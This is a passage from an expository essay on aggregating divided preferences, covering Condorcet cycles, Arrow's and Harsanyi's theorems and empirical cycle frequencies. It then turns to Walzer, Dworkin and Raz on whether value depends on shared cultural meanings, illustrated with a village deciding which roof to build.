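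Comparing countries also can't show what happens as a society grows. That requires following the same society over time, as Young and colleagues did for the United States between 1988 and 2024. Separation there rose from 0.22 to 0.36, while disagreement within the clusters and their relative sizes hardly changed. The population also grew, from about 245 million to 340 million, but the timing doesn't fit the idea that growth divides people. From 1988 to 2008 the country gained about 60 million people, and separation was roughly flat. Nearly all of the rise in separation came between 2008 and 2020, when the country gained fewer than 30 million.

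## Ranking options for a society whose members disagree

Americans' opinions moved further apart after 2008, but some outcomes could still be better or worse for the United States as a whole. People who disagree may have preferences that can be combined into one ranking. Aggregation is any rule that turns individuals' preferences or welfare into a group ranking, and economists have worked out in some detail what such rules can do.

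### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose a village of three households has timber for one roof. It can go on the midwife's house, the storyteller's hall or the shrine.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Millers** | Midwife | Storyteller | Shrine |
| **The Weavers** | Storyteller | Shrine | Midwife |
| **The Potters** | Shrine | Midwife | Storyteller |

The Millers and the Potters prefer the midwife to the storyteller, so she wins that vote by two to one. The Millers and the Weavers prefer the storyteller to the shrine. But the Weavers and the Potters prefer the shrine to the midwife. The majority's preferences go in a circle, although each household's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

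Whoever sets the order of the votes in the village can decide the outcome, because the option held back until last always wins. If the village first chooses between the midwife and the storyteller, and then between the winner and the shrine, the shrine gets the roof. If it starts with the storyteller and the shrine, the midwife gets the roof.

These households want different things, but people with identical values can also produce a cycle when their interests conflict. Suppose all three care only about grain and vote on how to share twelve sacks. One proposal gives the Millers eight, the Weavers four and the Potters none. The Weavers and the Potters would both do better with shares of 0, 8 and 4. The Millers and the Potters then prefer 4, 0 and 8, and after that the Millers and the Weavers prefer the original proposal.

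### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. He set out conditions that a good rule might have to meet, which now usually appear in the form used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014):

1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
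3. If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher for the group.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition goes by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen notes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that this is true even with only two people.

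To see why, suppose that Ada prefers the midwife to the storyteller, Ben prefers the storyteller, and the rule ranks the midwife higher. By the independence condition, it must do so whenever Ada and Ben differ in this way, whatever they think of the shrine. Now let their full rankings be:

- Ada: midwife, storyteller, shrine
- Ben: storyteller, shrine, midwife

The midwife ranks above the storyteller, as we assumed. The storyteller ranks above the shrine, because Ada and Ben both think so. The midwife must therefore rank above the shrine, or there would be a cycle. But only Ada prefers the midwife to the shrine, so she has prevailed over Ben on another pair of options. We can repeat the reasoning with the options in different positions until she prevails on every pair, which makes her a dictator. Ranking the midwife and the storyteller equal doesn't prevent this. The midwife would still rank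 above the shrine, and from there Ada would prevail on every pair, including the one we assumed to be tied.

Arrow's theorem therefore applies to small societies as well as large ones. Neither a couple choosing among three holidays nor a nation can find a rule that meets the five conditions. The proof requires a finite number of people, so the result changes only when the population is infinite.

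The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular society lacks a ranking. Arrow required one rule to work for every possible combination of preferences, but many combinations cause no trouble. If the Weavers came to agree with the Millers, a majority vote would reproduce the ranking the two households share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, "preference" is to some extent a technical term here, and Arrow's use of "social preference" doesn't presuppose that groups have beliefs or desires, so Schumpeter's objection that a society has no brain or nerves doesn't apply.

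James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group need not have the consistency we expect of a person. Arrow later replied that without it, the group's choice can depend on the path taken to reach it, as it does when the village votes on the roof. Weakening the condition slightly, so that ties need not be consistent, doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every additional rule this allows creates an oligarchy, a group that gets whatever its members all prefer and in which each member can veto anything else.

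### How common cycles are

If each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Twelve of them produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6%. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the probabilities for larger cases, from which we can work out the chance that no option beats all the others:

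| Number of options | Three voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

With three options, having no overall winner is the same as having a cycle. With more options, the losing ones can also form cycles, which these figures exclude. The chance of having no overall winner is 49% with ten options and very many voters, so adding options raises it much more than adding voters does.

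Even the small rise from 5.6% to 8.8% depends on the assumption that all rankings are equally popular, which makes every majority in a large population very narrow. If 20% of people instead have one ranking and 16% have each of the other five, three people picked at random have a 5.5% chance of a cycle. In a nation of 50 million the chance is practically zero, because about 52% of people will agree with the most popular ranking on every pair of options. Tsetlin et al. proved that, with three options, equally popular rankings are the worst case for a very large electorate, unless majority preferences in the underlying distribution of opinion already fail to form a ranking.

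If a nation consisted of three equal blocs with the rankings of the Millers, the Weavers and the Potters, its majority preferences would certainly form a cycle, but three people picked at random from it would produce one only 22% of the time. A larger population reflects the underlying pattern of opinion more closely, whether or not that pattern contains a cycle.

Until recently it was unclear which kind of pattern is usual. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed a debate in which some scholars thought cycles very relevant to democracy and others thought them practically irrelevant. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. More than 420,000 people had rated how much they liked each party or candidate, so the researchers could work out who would have won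 every two-way contest. All 212 parliamentary elections had an overall winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had none, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers corrected for groups of voters who were underrepresented in the sample. They also checked all 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five.

This is strong evidence about national elections, but they may be less prone to cycles than other votes, because parties usually compete from recognisable positions on the left or right. Legislators who vote on a bill and several amendments have more ways to disagree. Harrison-Trainor cites research that found cycles in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments and in the US House of Representatives, over a 1953 farm spending bill. When self-interested people vote on how to share a fixed sum, a majority can always find a division it prefers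 to the current one.

### Options that lie along a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a condition under which cycles can't occur. Suppose a village must decide whether to open its shrine every day, only on feast days, or never. A worshipper most wants it open every day and least wants it closed, with feast days in between. An opponent ranks the options in the reverse order. A neighbour enjoys the festivals, so she ranks feast days first, but she would rather have no shrine than hear its bells every morning.

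"Feast days" beats "every day" with the votes of the opponent and the neighbour, and beats "never" with the votes of the worshipper and the neighbour. All three voters' preferences are single-peaked. The options lie along a line, and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point. Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always gives a ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other.

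The villagers disagree about ends. The worshipper thinks prayer at the shrine is a duty, and the opponent thinks it is an offence. They agree only that opening on feast days lies between opening daily and not opening at all. This agreement is enough for a consistent majority ranking, though it is much less than a shared value.

The condition fails if somebody ranks the middle option last. A purist, for example, might want the shrine closed but prefer opening it every day to opening it only on feast days, which would turn it into a fairground. If this purist replaces the opponent, "every day" beats "feast days", which beats "never", which beats "every day".

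A few such people do little harm in a large population. Barbaro and Kurella found that about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three Dutch parties in the 2017 election, and fewer than 20% put the party in the middle last. That was enough to prevent a cycle, although the contests were very close. Most of the elections in their data involved more than one line of conflict, usually two or three. So opinion needs only a rough structure to prevent a cycle, and people may be able to create one by talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christian List and colleagues found that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

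A majority ranking shows only which option would win a vote. In a dispute over bells, a neighbour who dislikes them has as much influence on the ranking as a worshipper whose way of life is at stake.

### What comparisons between people add

Suppose 60 villagers rank the storyteller first, the midwife second and the shrine third, while the other 40 rank the midwife first, the shrine second and the storyteller third. Barbaro and Kurella use this pattern to show how two reasonable rules can pick different winners. The storyteller wins by majority vote. The Borda count gives three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, so the midwife wins by 240 points to 220.

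If the village struck the shrine off the list and awarded two points for first place and one for second, the storyteller would win by 160 to 140. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition. That may be an advantage, since the 40 villagers who ranked even the shrine above the storyteller may feel strongly about him. But a ranking only hints at strong feelings, and people can fake them by moving a rival to the bottom of their lists. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

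It would be better to know how much each person stands to gain. Perhaps the 60 would gain 1 each from the storyteller's roof, while the 40, who expect difficult births, would gain 10 each from the midwife's. The totals are 60 and 400. But we can add these numbers only if everyone's gains are in the same unit. If the figures measure only the strength of each person's preferences on their own scale, we could multiply each story lover's figures by ten, raising the storyteller's total to 600, and still describe the same preferences. In 1970 Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even when the rule can use such private measures of strength. Escaping it requires interpersonal comparisons.

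In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded many colleagues that comparisons of different people's well-being have no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote, in a passage that Sen quotes. But doing without these comparisons has awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich man, Peter, and a poor man, Paul. Paul wants some of Peter's money for food, and Peter wants to keep it. If their fortunes were reversed, Paul would be rich and want some of poor Peter's money for another sports car, and Peter would still want to keep it. Each man's preferences are the same in both cases, so a rule that looks only at who prefers what has to treat a transfer from rich to poor exactly like a transfer from poor to rich.

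Another way around Arrow's impossibility result is to have everyone grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, then rank the options by their middle grade. This meets Arrow's conditions in a form adapted to grades, and Arrow acknowledged the possibility in a 2012 interview. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the method, insisted that people must have a common language of grades. If one person's "good" might be another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. Grading therefore requires people to agree on what counts as "excellent" or "poor", but they can still give the shrine opposite grades.

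### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, came to the idea of a social total from choices that involve risk. His theorem has four premises:

1. The population is fixed, and the probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them.
2. Each person's preferences among risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility. We can then assign numbers, called utilities, so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability.
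3. The ranking of prospects for society obeys the same axioms.
4. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good for society.

It follows that utility for a society of *n* people is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

which is how Mongin (1994) states the result. The reasoning is fairly short. By the fourth premise, the social utility of a prospect depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two prospects gives each person the average of two utilities, and by the third premise its social utility must also be the average of the two social utilities. The same holds for gambles at any other odds. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, always turns averages into averages in this way.

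The theorem does not require people to want the same things, and it does not limit their number. It would be a powerful reply to anyone who thinks a divided nation has no overall good, but critics have doubted whether either its premises or the numbers it uses can support that conclusion.

The premises don't determine the weights. We can double all of Ada's utilities without changing her preferences, so giving Ada and Ben equal weight means nothing until somebody has compared their units. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's view that equal weights follow from rationality alone, because an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anybody. But the impartial person can't choose on that basis without already knowing how being Ada compares with being Ben.

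The utilities may also not measure how well people's lives go. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose well-being has a scale from 0 to 100, and a cautious person is indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for well-being of 0, 25 and 100 represent this preference. If two people share that attitude to risk, their utilities add up to 10 when both have a well-being of 25, and also when one has 100 and the other has 0, although total well-being is twice as large in the second case. Utilitarians wanted to maximise total well-being, and a weighted sum of such utilities doesn't measure it.

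According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists first welcomed Harsanyi's results as pathbreaking, but Sen later dismissed them as hardly relevant to social ethics. Mongin argued in 1994 that at least one of Sen's major objections can be answered, though several questions of interpretation remain open.

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the third premise in 1967. If a doctor can save only one of two equally sick children, it may make no difference to society which child lives. Expected utility then implies that tossing a coin is just as good as picking one child. Most people think the toss is better because it gives both children a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, but then they need to say how bad the unfairness is.

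Disagreement about probabilities also causes problems, because it makes unanimity a poor guide to what is good for people. Two farmers may each willingly bet their farm on whether the shrine will bring rain, because each is certain of winning. Both prefer to make the bet, but one of them will lose their farm.

### Comparisons that are only roughly right

Economists had mostly assumed either that we can compare people's gains exactly or that we can't compare them at all. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examines the cases in between. Suppose two proposals each affect three households, and we are unsure of the right unit for each household, so the true size of each gain or loss could be anything from half to double the recorded figure.

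| | Midwife's roof | Shrine roof |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses as recorded | 6, 3, −1 | 3, 1, −2 |
| Recorded total | 8 | 2 |
| Lowest possible total | 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 − 4 = −2 |
| Highest possible total | 12 + 6 − 0.5 = 17.5 | 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 |

The midwife's roof is an improvement under every permitted choice of units, even though one household loses by it. Whether the shrine roof is an improvement depends on the choice of units. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

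More precise comparisons between people let us rank more options. The total for the midwife's roof stays positive if the units are off by less than a factor of three. For the shrine roof, the limit is about 1.4. If we allowed no comparisons, we could call a change an improvement only when nobody lost. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon obtained something similar in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* for people who can't rank every option even for themselves. Their version of the theorem yields a set of aggregation rules instead of a single one.

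Hayek concluded that, without a common unit, a service cannot have a value to society. But if a judgement holds for every reasonable choice of units, we don't need to know which one is correct.

### Errors in a village and in a nation

Comparing the gains of 50 million strangers is in one respect easier than comparing those of 150 neighbours. Suppose a reform would benefit people by 0.1 each on average, and our estimate for any one person is typically wrong by 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the population. In a village of 150, the true total is 15 and the typical error is about 37, so we can't tell whether the reform helps. In a nation of 50 million, the true total is 5 million and the typical error is about 21,000, or 0.4%.

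Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proved a general result of this kind. He assumed that comparisons between people are meaningful in principle, but that nobody knows the right factor for converting each person's utility into a common unit, and that observers also misjudge the utilities themselves. An official who simply averages the observed utilities, and picks the option with the highest average, will probably come close to the best option if the population is at least

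8(*M*²*s*² + *e*²) / (*pd*²).

Here *M* limits how large people's utilities typically are, *s*² is the variance of the conversion factors, and *e*² is the maximum variance of the errors in observing utility. The official accepts a probability *p* of choosing an option that falls short of the best one by more than *d*. In Pivato's example, *M* is 5, *s*² is 1, *e*² is 5, *p* is 1% and *d* is 0.2, and the formula gives a population of 600,000.

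The errors have to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose a fifth of the people worship at the shrine. Closing it would harm each worshipper by 3 and benefit everyone else by 0.5 each, but officials who have never prayed there count each worshipper's loss as 1. In a village of 150, they calculate a net gain of 60 − 30 = 30, when there is a net loss of 90 − 60 = 30. In a nation of 50 million, they calculate a net gain of 10 million, when there is a net loss of 10 million. The error is proportionally the same, and surveying more people in the same way will not reveal it.

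A mistake that applies equally to everyone can be harmless. If officials recorded all gains and losses at half their true size, the total would be half as large but would still have the right sign. Errors are dangerous when they affect one group and not another, and this happens in a divided village as much as in a divided nation. The same distinction affects how cautious we should be with Sen's method, in which we find the lowest possible total for a nation by halving every winner's gain and doubling every loser's loss. Independent errors are very unlikely to line up that way, but errors could easily do so if most of the losers belong to a single misunderstood minority.

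### Whether the choice of rule is neutral

All of this may seem only to move the disagreement. Instead of arguing about the shrine, people can argue about the rule. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments". Sen points out that if we maximise total utility, we give less to a disabled person who gets less enjoyment out of each pound, which many people find outrageous. Suppose we could measure how well off three households would be under each plan for the timber:

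| | Midwife | Storyteller | Shrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Millers | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| The Weavers | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| The Potters | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | 15 | 17 | 10 |
| **Worst-off household** | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The storyteller's roof has the highest total and would win a majority vote, but the midwife's is best for the worst-off household. Someone who says the storyteller's roof is worth more to the village relies on a view about fairness that the neighbours may reject. Anyone who chooses the weights for an index of national welfare also relies on such a view.

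The objection is correct, but its force is limited because all three rules rank the shrine last, although the Potters would put it first. The villagers can therefore rank it last without settling which rule is best. Rules also commonly agree in real cases. In the elections Barbaro and Kurella studied, 93.4% of the winners by the Borda count would also have won every two-way contest.

Refusing to compare people's gains isn't neutral, because if a change needs everyone's consent, whoever benefits from existing arrangements can block it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* suggests that Arrow's theorem may mainly show how hard it is to judge social welfare from people's preference orderings alone. On that reading, the remedy is to make the value judgements openly.

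Shared values matter more when officials impose a standard than when an observer judges by it. Officials who tax a rich caste to help a poor one need a justification beyond arithmetic, and shared values may well help provide it.

A society's size matters in one dispute about rules, the dispute over whose feelings should count. Suppose ten people worship at a shrine, and closing it would reduce the welfare of each by 100. The shrine slightly offends everyone else, reducing their welfare by 0.01 each. In a village with 140 other people, the offence adds up to 1.4, so the shrine should stay. In a nation with 10 million others, it adds up to 100,000, far more than the worshippers' total loss of 1,000. Harsanyi avoided some results of this kind by excluding preferences that come from malice or envy. But people who believe that the shrine corrupts their children will not accept that their concern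 is malice.

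## Whether value depends on shared practices and meanings

Officials deciding whether to close a shrine need to know what people stand to lose. A worshipper would describe a holy place, while a neighbour might describe a noisy building full of superstition. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that communities give goods their meanings and that these meanings determine who should have them, so nobody can share out a good fairly without knowing what it means to the people concerned.

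Walzer was writing about justice, but his argument extends easily to social value. If a thing has no worth apart from what it means to a community, then people who share no meanings have no common way to say what it is worth to them all. This is probably the best philosophical case for limiting social value to communities that share values, because it doesn't rely on ignorance or on flaws in market prices.

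### Walzer on the meaning of goods

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The goods that people share out are products of social life. People conceive of them and create them together.
2. No list of basic goods fits every society, unless we describe the goods so abstractly that the list can't tell us who should get what.
3. Once we understand what a good means to people, we know on what grounds they should share it out.
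4. Different goods have different meanings, so each belongs to a sphere with its own principle. In the United States, for example, medical care should go to those who need it and punishment to those who deserve it.
5. A society is just if it keeps to its members' shared understandings, and unjust if success in one sphere gives people control of another, as when a rich man buys votes.

One of Walzer's examples was bread, which can be a staple food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a way to welcome a guest. A priest who gave bread only to baptised people would be cruel at a soup kitchen but may be acting properly at Communion. Walzer added that if the gods demanded that people burn their bread instead of eating it, it would be unclear which use took priority.

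Shared meanings can determine who should get bread, but they don't change how well it feeds people. A kilogram supplies about 2,500 kilocalories, enough to feed an adult for a day in any community. People who burn their bread for the gods during a famine will starve, even though they may be acting well by their own standards.

Medical care is a clearer example of how priorities can differ. Medieval Christian communities provided for the cure of souls and left the cure of bodies largely to private means, while modern societies do the reverse. Walzer didn't think philosophers could say which was right. But the American public already paid for medical research, hospitals and some people's treatment. He took this as evidence that Americans regarded medical care as a need, and concluded that they should provide it equally to everyone.

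Even complete agreement about what goods mean would not produce a ranking of them. Walzer gave each good its own principle of distribution so that nobody would have to weigh one person's yacht against another's political influence. A Hutterite colony might therefore know who should receive medicine and who should preach without knowing whether medicine or preaching is worth more to the colony.

### When people disagree about meanings

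The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books and thought it could not help a country like the United States. Americans paid taxes to provide medical care for the old and some of the poor, but the middle classes could buy much better care. Dworkin asked why the private care should count for less than the public care in showing what medicine meant to Americans. Even people who wanted everyone to have some care disagreed about whether it should include elective surgery or heart transplants. He argued that if justice consists in following shared understandings, then no solution can be just where people have no shared understandings, and politics becomes a selfish struggle.

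Walzer replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that people within one tradition may interpret it differently. He thought such disputes revealed shared meanings, since people on both sides argue in the same terms. In American disputes over affirmative action, for example, both sides accepted that jobs should have some connection with talent. People from radically different traditions have less in common to appeal to, so between them, he wrote, "Politics must sometimes substitute for justice", so that a common life can slowly develop.

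The shrine could cause either kind of dispute. Worshippers who quarrel over whether women may lead the prayers can all appeal to the same scriptures, which a worshipper cannot do with a neighbour who thinks the worship wicked. Walzer had written that a society should be "faithful to the disagreements" by giving people ways to express and settle them, and by providing "alternative distributions". Dworkin asked whether this meant medical care for the poor in some cities but not in others. Walzer answered that it might, if people in those cities understood medical care in radically different ways. A nation could likewise have shrines in some towns and none in others. Small societies are less able to accommodate disagreement this way, and a village with one street could not do it at all, because everybody lives within earshot of the bells.

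Small communities have disputes both between traditions and within them. The ranchers of Antelope and Rajneesh's followers came from different traditions, while the Hutterites who split in 1992 had shared one for more than four centuries.

Dworkin also criticised Walzer's account of disputes within a tradition. He offered three readings of American practice in medicine. Medicine might belong to the market, with some inconsistent exceptions. It might be distributed by need, with inconsistent lapses in favour of the rich. Or justice might require a market with exactly the exceptions Americans had made. Walzer had proposed to choose between such readings as Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, decides hard legal cases, by looking for the principles that underlie past decisions. But Dworkin pointed out that when several principles fit the record, Hercules chooses the one closest to abstract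 justice. If Walzer did the same, he would be relying on a standard that the community's practices had not supplied.

Dworkin also denied that traditions are like clubs, with each person a member of exactly one. American liberals and supporters of the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian movement, agreed that the state must treat everyone justly but disagreed sharply about its proper role in citizens' moral lives. So they shared a tradition only if we describe it abstractly.

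The strongest objection to the idea that social value requires shared values is that the requirement is unclear. If members must agree in detail, even a village will usually fail to meet it. If they need to agree only on very general principles, a nation of 50 million may meet it. Anyone who imposes the requirement has to say how much agreement is enough, and why slightly less would mean that nothing in the society has social value.

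In *Social Meanings and the Cultural Theory of Goods*, Reiner (2016) reads Walzer as requiring less agreement among a society's members. On this reading, Walzer's most important contribution was to treat goods as cultural products whose meanings we have to interpret. An interpretation can be good even if some members of the society reject it. That makes the theory more plausible for divided societies, but it doesn't answer Dworkin's question about what makes one interpretation better than another.

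### An agreed caste system

Dworkin's other main objection was that Walzer's theory approves of any injustice that people have come to accept. Suppose everyone in a village, including the lowest caste, believes the highest caste should have most of the grain. Walzer had said such a system can be just if the society's traditions support it. Dworkin replied that "justice is our critic not our mirror". He was describing a tradition he thought Americans share, in which people may question any settled arrangement, so Walzer ought to respect it too. This is a good argument about the United States, but the caste village may have no such tradition.

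Walzer's letter put off discussing caste, but he had already stressed in *Spheres of Justice* that the agreement must be real. If low-caste villagers are angry about their share, the meanings are not fully shared, even if they dare not complain. He also thought that a visitor could properly try to convince the villagers that their doctrines were false. Few real caste systems have had everyone's agreement. In India in 1927, B. R. Ambedkar, who came from an untouchable caste, led a protest at which his followers burned the *Laws of Manu*, an ancient text that supports caste.

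Walzer returned to the problem in "Maximalism and The Social Critic", a chapter of *Thick and Thin* (1994). He acknowledged that readers often accused *Spheres of Justice* of ruling out radical criticism, and he defended criticism from within a culture. His earlier letter gave examples of such criticism, including complaints that the wealthy buy and sell public offices, or that punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty. People who make these complaints don't need a principle from outside their culture, because their neighbours already believe that punishment is for the guilty. In the caste village, a critic could condemn a priest who took bribes to overlook breaches of the rules. But if everyone accepts that birth should decide who eats well, and nothing else in the tradition conflicts with this, the critic has no shared belief to appeal to in challenging it.

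The same book opens with television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer understood the signs at once and supported the marchers' demands for an end to arbitrary arrests and party officials' privileges. He could do so without knowing what sort of health service they favoured. He called this minimal morality thin, as opposed to the thick morality of a particular culture. According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, thin morality includes objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor.

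Walzer can use thin morality to condemn a caste system that relies on beatings. It also gives strangers some common basis for saying that a change, such as the end of a tyranny, has been good for a society. But he held that thin morality does not stand alone, and consists of "reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". That makes its authority hard to explain. Suppose everyone in some society thinks it is fine to beat the lowest caste. If thin morality is only what all moralities share, it no longer includes an objection to these beatings. If the beatings are wrong anyway, the reason cannot be that the society's members share an objection to them. A better explanation is that beatings hurt people everywhere, which is a fact about human beings and not about their cultures.

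Walzer seems to have moved some way towards wider standards. In *Shared understandings, collective autonomy, and global equality*, Armstrong finds a surprising degree of sympathy for global distributive justice in Walzer's later work. Readers had usually taken him to oppose it, partly because cultures disagree about the goods to be shared.

### Raz on practices that create value

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, agreed that many goods are creations of a culture, but did not conclude that they are good only for people who share it. He argued that some values exist only if there is, or once was, a social practice that sustains them. Nobody could conduct an opera well or badly before there were operas, and there could be no brilliant checkmates before people played chess. Raz thought it made little sense to say that Haydn, who transformed the string quartet,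 had discovered a form of excellence that everyone before him had missed.

According to Raz, a practice sustains a value if people behave roughly as they would if they knew about the value, and do so because they openly believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. They don't have to understand the value correctly. Villagers who sing at a shrine to bring rain may be sustaining a fine tradition of singing, even though their singing doesn't cause rain.

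Raz holds that a practice is necessary for such a value but not sufficient. People can devote themselves to something worthless or evil, and anyone may use any argument or information to show that they are doing so. The practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible. So general acceptance of a caste system would not make it good. In a footnote, Raz gives religious values as an example of false ones. If he is right about them, the worshippers' devotion doesn't give the shrine religious value, though the shrine may still have value for its architecture, its music or the company it provides.

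Raz also distinguished his view from the idea that all value is conventional. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because people think they do. But people's opinion is not what makes lilies beautiful, although we might never have learned to appreciate their beauty without our culture.

Raz's claim mainly covers the arts, leisure, personal relationships and institutions. It does not cover pure sensual pleasure, the beauty of a sunset, freedom or the value of people themselves. It also excludes things that are valuable only for what they bring about, such as food and shelter as means of survival. The storyteller's art therefore depends on a shared practice for its value, but the midwife's work in keeping mothers alive does not.

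Raz thought that many values his claim doesn't cover still depend on practices for their *point*. Freedom matters because it lets people pursue worthwhile things, and practices create most of the things that can give a life meaning. Friendships, work and stories, for example, help make life worth living for the mother whom the midwife saves. Nobody's life gets its meaning from a series of pleasant sensations or from not being a murderer.

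### Local and radical relativism

Raz's view can sound like relativism, so he began by separating a mild form of relativism from an extreme one. He called the mild form local relativism, and it is the idea behind the advice to do in Rome as the Romans do. For example, a British driver in France should drive on the right because that is the French practice, but the practice matters only because of a principle that applies in both countries, that drivers should not endanger people. Even if local relativism were extended so that the rightness of every action depended on local practice, it would still rest on the universal principle that people should follow local practice.

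Radical relativism does without any universal principle. On this view, every standard of value is valid only where people practise it, or under some other social condition. Raz asked whether this claim is itself relative:

- If it isn't, then at least one standard is not relative, so the claim is false.
- If it is, then it is true only in some societies, so it is false that all standards must be relative everywhere.
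- If it is relative and no society accepts it, then no standard is relative at all.

Radical relativists can avoid the contradiction by saying that truth is always relative to a perspective. But suppose an abolitionist says slavery is wrong and a slave owner says it is right. They seem to contradict each other, yet on this account each could be correct from his own perspective, and they would not really disagree. Raz accepted that a theory designed to reform our thinking is bound to change it, but he thought this change was a last resort, needed only if there is no better way to make sense of our disagreements about value.

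Raz proposed that practices determine whether certain values come into existence, but not where those values apply. "Once a value comes into being it bears on everything, without restriction," he wrote. The Athenian festivals where audiences first watched Greek tragedies ended long ago, but the plays are still good, even in countries where nobody has heard of them. Raz accepted that readers might classify his view as a special kind of local or radical relativism, or as neither.

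Walzer's view is closer to local relativism than to radical relativism. He argued that we should respect each society's meanings because all human beings create cultures and live in worlds of meaning that they have made. This principle is universal, and critics can use it to ask whether a caste system lets its lowest members take part in making its meanings.

### Standards that conflict

Raz reconciles universal values with conflicting standards by arguing that we usually judge a thing as a member of a kind. We can call one building an excellent Byzantine church and another an excellent Gothic one, although features that make the first good would spoil the second. Both are therefore good buildings. He says the same about systems of criminal justice, which can be good in incompatible ways. Likewise, people in a nation might admire one storyteller for his brevity and another for his digressions.

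On Raz's account, a large society can contain many valuable things without the single scale of ends that Hayek thought necessary for value to society. But Raz also held that works of different kinds are often incommensurable, so officials can't use his account to decide whether to spend money on opera or on chess clubs.

Judging things by kind is also less helpful with the shrine. It can show that some apparent contradictions are not real, but the contradiction over the shrine is real, because the opponents think that people should not worship there at all, not that it is a good shrine of an unfamiliar kind.

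Korsgaard (2003), one of three philosophers who commented on Raz's lectures, argued in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* that humanity is the ultimate source of value. She drew on Kant's view that the fundamental characteristic of human beings is their power to set ends. That would give value a basis in every society, however much their practices differ. Raz agreed that people's own value does not depend on practices, but he thought there was little point in being able to value things unless there were things worth valuing. On either view, a mother in childbirth matters whether or not her neighbours share her beliefs.

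Bernard Williams, another of the commentators, had earlier argued that moral judgements of a society lose their point when its way of life is no longer a real option for us. This is a problem for Raz's claim that a value, once it exists, applies to everything. We can sensibly admire a Bronze Age bowl by standards that later potters developed, but it would be odd to blame a Bronze Age chief for not holding elections by secret ballot.

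Another doubt is how far outsiders can grasp a value. In a companion book, Raz held that we can state what makes something valuable without naming any person, place or time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Value, Respect, and Attachment* raises the possibility that examples are sometimes a perfectly good explanation, as when someone conveys the beauty of a melody by humming it with the right phrasing. The storyteller's jokes may be like this. An outsider might have to learn the language and hear them, because no description would be enough. But outsiders do learn languages, so the jokes' value isn't confined to the village, even if it is hard for outsiders to appreciate.

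### How many people a practice needs

Raz thought disagreements about cultural values were likely to arise in "mass mobile societies", because people pass on knowledge of these values mainly through personal contact and can't fully put it into words. Someone who is good at choosing wines, for example, can't fully explain how she does it. This is a reason to expect size to matter, but mobility may matter more, since a large population that stayed in place could pass on its traditions as a village does.

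Raz also thought such disagreements have limits. Readers who argue about a novel can still agree that imagination counts in its favour, and he took it as known that Tolstoy was a better novelist than Elizabeth Gaskell. Sometimes a practice doesn't settle which of two accounts of a value is correct, and then both may be right, just as two pianists can give different and equally good interpretations of a Schubert sonata. Some questions about how good the storyteller is may therefore have no single answer, even in the village.

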